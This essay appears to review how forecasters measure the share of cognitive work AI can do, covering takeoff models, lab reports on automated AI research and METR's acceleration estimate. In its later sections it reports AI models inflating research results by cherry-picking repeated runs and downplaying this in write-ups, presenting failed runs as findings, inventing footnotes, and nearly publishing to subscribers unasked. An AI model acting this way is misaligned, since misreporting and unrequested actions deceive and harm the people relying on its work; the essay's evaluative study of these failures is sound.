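If each unit of output needs a tenth of the labour, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. Suppose the price also falls to a tenth. If the quantity sold rises in proportion as the price falls (an elasticity of one), it grows tenfold and employment stays the same. If the elasticity is one half, the quantity grows to only 3.2 times its original level, and more than two thirds of the jobs disappear. A tenfold increase is plausible for software, where people have many unmet wants, but harder to imagine for payroll processing or tax returns.

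Better quality could raise demand further. Quality can improve because people do their remaining tasks better when they have more time for them, which Gans and Avi Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend longer on strategy.

Wages depend on which tenth of the work remains. Gans draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that if AI removes the easier tasks, the job needs more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. If AI removes the harder tasks, more people can do the job, so wages can fall while employment rises. Anthropic's data suggest that the second case may be more common. The tasks people bring to Claude typically require 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks. Travel agents, for example, would keep printing tickets and collecting payments while AI planned the itineraries.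 But Anthropic cautions that years of education are not the same as expertise. By its measure, an electrician needs little education to connect wires to circuit breakers, although Autor and Thompson would count this as expert work.

The remaining tenth may also move to a different job. If AI reads medical images, a hospital could ask its radiologists to advise other doctors and monitor the AI, or it could hire a specialist for the monitoring. A study that assumes occupations stay the same would miss such changes in who does the work.

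Large effects on jobs could come well before AI does 90% of cognitive work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher.

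## What can these estimates tell forecasters about transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often define its arrival as the point when AI can do a certain share of cognitive work, such as "100% of cognitive tasks", but they rarely measure that share. Instead, they predict the date from other quantities, usually the growth of computing power.

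### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate 100%. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if firms could profitably use it to do so after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

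Weighting tasks by wages from a fixed year is sensible. If the weights followed current wages, a task would lose weight as AI made it cheaper, and AI could take over many jobs without its measured share rising much.

Davidson combines computing power and better algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. His best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20%. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would cross that gap in four years; at thirtyfold a year, it would take 2.7. But in his model, growth speeds up along the way, because investors spend more as AI earns more and AI does a growing part of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson thought AI had about an even chance of crossing the gap in under three years, and roughly a one in four chance of crossing it in under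 one.

Nobody knows how much effective compute AI would need to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, so forecasters need another sign that it has reached that level. Davidson suggests using the monetary value of the tasks. He estimates that 1% of the world's cognitive tasks is worth roughly $500 billion a year, so 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year.

AI companies still earn much less than that. By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025, which corresponds to 0.06% of cognitive tasks. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If the eightfold rate lasted all year, $30 billion would become $240 billion, or about 0.5% of cognitive tasks. Revenue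 would then reach $10 trillion in less than two more years at the same rate, or in a little over three at the 2024 rate.

However, revenue is a poor measure of the value of the work AI does. Todd points out that competition from open models probably keeps prices below value. Suppose firms pay a tenth as much for AI as they used to pay people for the same work. Then $240 billion of revenue would correspond to $2.4 trillion of labour, or almost 5% of cognitive tasks. If they paid a fortieth, the same revenue would correspond to about 20%, and AI would already have reached Davidson's starting point. Some revenue also comes from things nobody was ever paid to do, such as chatting with teenagers, and should not count. To use the check properly, someone would have to find out what firms paid for the same work before they gave it to AI.

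Revenue also reflects only what customers have bought, while Davidson's share includes everything they could automate within a year. The check would therefore lag behind that share if firms adopt AI slowly.

### GATE, and what "most" means

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) puts a similar idea into a full model of the economy. Investors buy computing power and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Investors in the model spend more today if they expect automation to pay off later. The model has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

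Both models assume a curve that links the share of tasks AI can do to effective compute. The shape of that curve determines how much warning people get. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks now and will be able to do 100% after four more tenfold increases in effective compute. If each increase adds 20 percentage points, the share passes through 40%, 60% and 80%. If the first three add only 5 points each, the share is still 35% before the last increase raises it to 100%. Good measurements of the share at several dates could show which curve is closer to the truth. This may be the best use of task shares in such models, but it requires a measure whose absolute values are accurate, and most existing measures are reliable only for ranking.

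Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers also leave open which tasks to count and how to weight them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper, proposes that "competent" AGI should match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under either definition, two people could agree on everything AI can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Someone who counted every exposed task could say AI had reached "most work" in 2023, while someone who relied on the Remote Labor Index would say AI is still far from it.

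Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended more on the wording than on a settled view of what AI will be able to do.

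### Why task shares could give early warning

The best argument for tracking task shares is that they cover many kinds of work. AI developers can train a model for one benchmark, but it is much harder to train one for thousands of unrelated tasks without making it more useful in general. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also argues that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, and that a list of tasks would at least show them which parts of a job a rising score does not cover.

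Repeated tests also avoid some of the problems with single estimates. The measured rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% between late 2025 and mid-2026. If the true share of freelance projects that AI can do were always half the measured rate, it would have risen from 1.25% to 7.9%. The growth is about sixfold either way, so a forecaster could get the growth rate right even though the measured level was wrong. This works only if the bias stays the same, which requires the same test tasks and the same standard for success each time. Exposure ratings from different years usually don't meet that condition because the rater has changed too.

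Breaking work into tasks also helps predict which parts AI will take over first. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits that order.

A forecaster can go further and attach dates to particular tasks. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three pieces of his own work and estimated when it would succeed:

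| Piece of work | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the interactive website for GATE | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Writing a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts are easy to check, unlike most predictions about AGI. A failure in 2026 would be weak evidence about the pace of progress. Ho expected only 0.25 successes by the end of the year (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10), so three failures would be the most likely outcome even if progress were exactly as fast as he thought.

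### Why the warning could fail

Tests stop being informative when AI gets close to the maximum score, because further improvement can no longer show up in the score. Ho points out that GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on GDPval soon after the test came out, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that requires AI to reproduce published research results. Models went from scoring about 20% to saturating it in fifteen months.

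Replacing tasks that AI has solved keeps a test useful, but scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's test of how well AI can do Epoch's own work, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. If a test has five remaining tasks with an average score of 65%, adding back one on which AI scores 100% would raise the average to 71%. A test that keeps dropping solved tasks could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

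Some tasks that look too simple to test are among the hardest to automate. Moving an article between websites takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious. The more successful of the two agents that tried it copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho also mentions evidence that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures.

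Judgement is another weak point. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A test made of well-specified assignments would not have revealed this weakness.

Forecasts based on a fixed list of today's tasks can be too early or too late. Ho expects forecasts of job losses to be too early. If AI could write good questions for Epoch AI's podcast, his colleagues would spend their time asking good follow-up questions during the recording, which nobody would have listed as a separate task beforehand. For AI research, though, the list could make forecasts of automation too late. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results. AI systems may have other ways of passing on what they found, so research could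 be fully automated while "writing memos" stays on the list as something AI does badly.

### AI research as the part that matters most

Many forecasters care more about AI research than about any other kind of cognitive work. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the feedback loop they have in mind, in which more capable AI can do more AI research, and that research produces more capable AI. If the loop ran without people, which the institute calls recursive self-improvement, AI could progress much faster than past trends suggest.

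An economy-wide share can't show how close AI is to automating AI research. The nearest O\*NET occupation, computer and information research scientists, employs roughly 40,000 Americans, or about 0.03% of workers. If AI could do all of their work and no one else's, the share would rise by only 0.03 percentage points, or perhaps 0.1 points if jobs were weighted by wages. Existing estimates differ from one another by hundreds of times that amount.

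O\*NET's description of the job is also too vague to help. One of its 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore proposed its own list in June 2026, with more than sixty research tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Monitoring a training run, for example, falls under running. Epoch AI tried to list two parts of a task separately if AI might automate them at very different times.

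Epoch AI's researchers then rated how far AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help that doesn't change how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

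They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They also don't know which research tasks AI would have to automate before progress accelerated sharply, so the average rating doesn't measure how far AI is from that point.

### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to level 4 on the scale. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 pieces of work from internal records into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

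A threshold can exaggerate a steady change, so the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much AI improved. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it. An average level for each month would show whether that happened.

OpenAI has published two reports on its research staff. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text that OpenAI's agents produced. Writing code dominated in January, and by August agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring. High-level planning still made up very little of the text. In total, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that leads to a finding.

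The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has figures closer to what forecasters want. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the estimated success rates on tasks that researchers handed to agents, with nobody stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

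The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, which is running a finished model for its users.

The mix of tasks changed after March, so part of the increase since then could come from researchers learning what to delegate, but probably not all of it. If the 25% for inference code is October's lowest rate for any kind of work, and it also applies to tasks of two to four hours, then no mix of tasks at October's rates could average 23%. The agents must then have improved at some kinds of work, unless researchers also began choosing easier tasks within each category.

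Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If those researchers delegated a tenth of their work and agents succeeded on 46% of it, agents would be doing less than 5% of their total work unaided.

### Can AI make a discovery of its own?

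These figures draw heavily on engineering tasks, so they leave open whether AI can carry a research project from an idea to a result. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

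Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gains from the human technique by a generous estimate, but it slowed training. Owen and Bye estimate 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains the rules didn't allow, and the remaining gains seem to have come from existing methods.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made chance variation look like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. This matters to forecasters almost as much as the 15%, because if people have to check every result, human time continues to limit how fast the research can go.

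Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not fully match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So carrying out a known idea seems to be an obstacle, as well as coming up with one.

The test may make AI look further behind than it is. It compared AI with an idea that had worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers with the same brief and budget would presumably have found nothing as good. It also covers only one innovation. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that AI's role in producing research ideas was changing within months.

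### Is research already speeding up?

Forecasters can also look directly for faster AI progress instead of relying on the task share. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

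The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Taken at face value, the result shows why the share of AI-led work is a poor guide to speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time, and nothing else changed, Anthropic's staff could work at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). But 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9 is an increase to 1.72. AI's help with the other 74% of the work would have to account for much of the difference between 1.35 and 1.72. A forecaster who waited for the AI-led share to become large would have missed most of the speed-up.

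What happens next depends on how hard the remaining work is to automate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's result as several months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

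Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They argue that if the remaining bottlenecks are hard to remove, they will hold back research just as weak links hold back output. Both sides can cite the fact that agents now do much of the engineering but little of the planning. Results from tests like Owen and Bye's over the next year should help to decide between the two views, because these tests measure the part of research on which they disagree.

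### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has already changed in a way that an economy-wide share would not show. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

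Official statistics count fewer than 3,000 mathematicians in the US. Together with roughly 50,000 university mathematics teachers, they make up about 0.04% of workers. AI could do all of their research without visibly changing any of the national percentages.

Exposure scores for mathematicians would not have shown the change either. GPT-4 already gave the occupation the maximum score in 2023, so the score could not rise as AI went from tidying up proofs to settling a famous conjecture.

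Success in mathematics does not mean that AI research must be next. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, as it did for the Unique Games Conjecture, so a model can try many arguments and keep one that works. Testing a new training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results, and Owen and Bye's agents exploited that noise. Even in mathematics, informal arguments need checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its other manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen more. Still, the new construction is strong evidence against the view that AI can do only the routine part of intellectual work.

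Proofs alone don't make AI transformative in the economic sense, and the Unique Games Conjecture won't raise GDP much by itself. They do show that AI can reach the top of a field before it can reliably move an article from one website to another. Forecasters therefore need different measures for different questions:

| Forecasting question | Measure that bears on it | What to watch out for |
|---|---|---|
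| Which occupations will AI affect first? | Exposure rankings | The order is more reliable than the percentages |
| How fast is AI improving at paid work? | Repeated tests with fixed tasks and a fixed bar | Scores near the maximum, and solved tasks that the testers drop |
| When will AI finish projects that take people weeks? | Time horizons, with tests on untidy work | Few long tasks, and shorter horizons for visual computer use |
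| Are workers handing over whole tasks? | Representative surveys of delegation | Automation that bypasses the workers surveyed |
| Has AI reached 20% of cognitive tasks by value? | AI revenue, adjusted for what the same work used to cost | Price cuts, slow adoption and spending on new activities |
| How much could output grow? | Wage-weighted share of worthwhile automation, and the human time still needed | Small errors matter a great deal at high shares |
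| How much AI research can AI do? | Ratings on Epoch AI's list, and success rates on delegated research tasks | Changes in what researchers delegate |
| Can AI make research discoveries? | Tests against unseen human innovations, such as Owen and Bye's | Few cases, and results that people have to check |
| Is AI research speeding up? | Rate of improvement compared with earlier years, as METR estimated | Redacted evidence, and benchmarks limited to well-defined tasks |
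| Could AI transform a small field? | Open problems solved in that field | Success may not carry over to fields where checking is hard |
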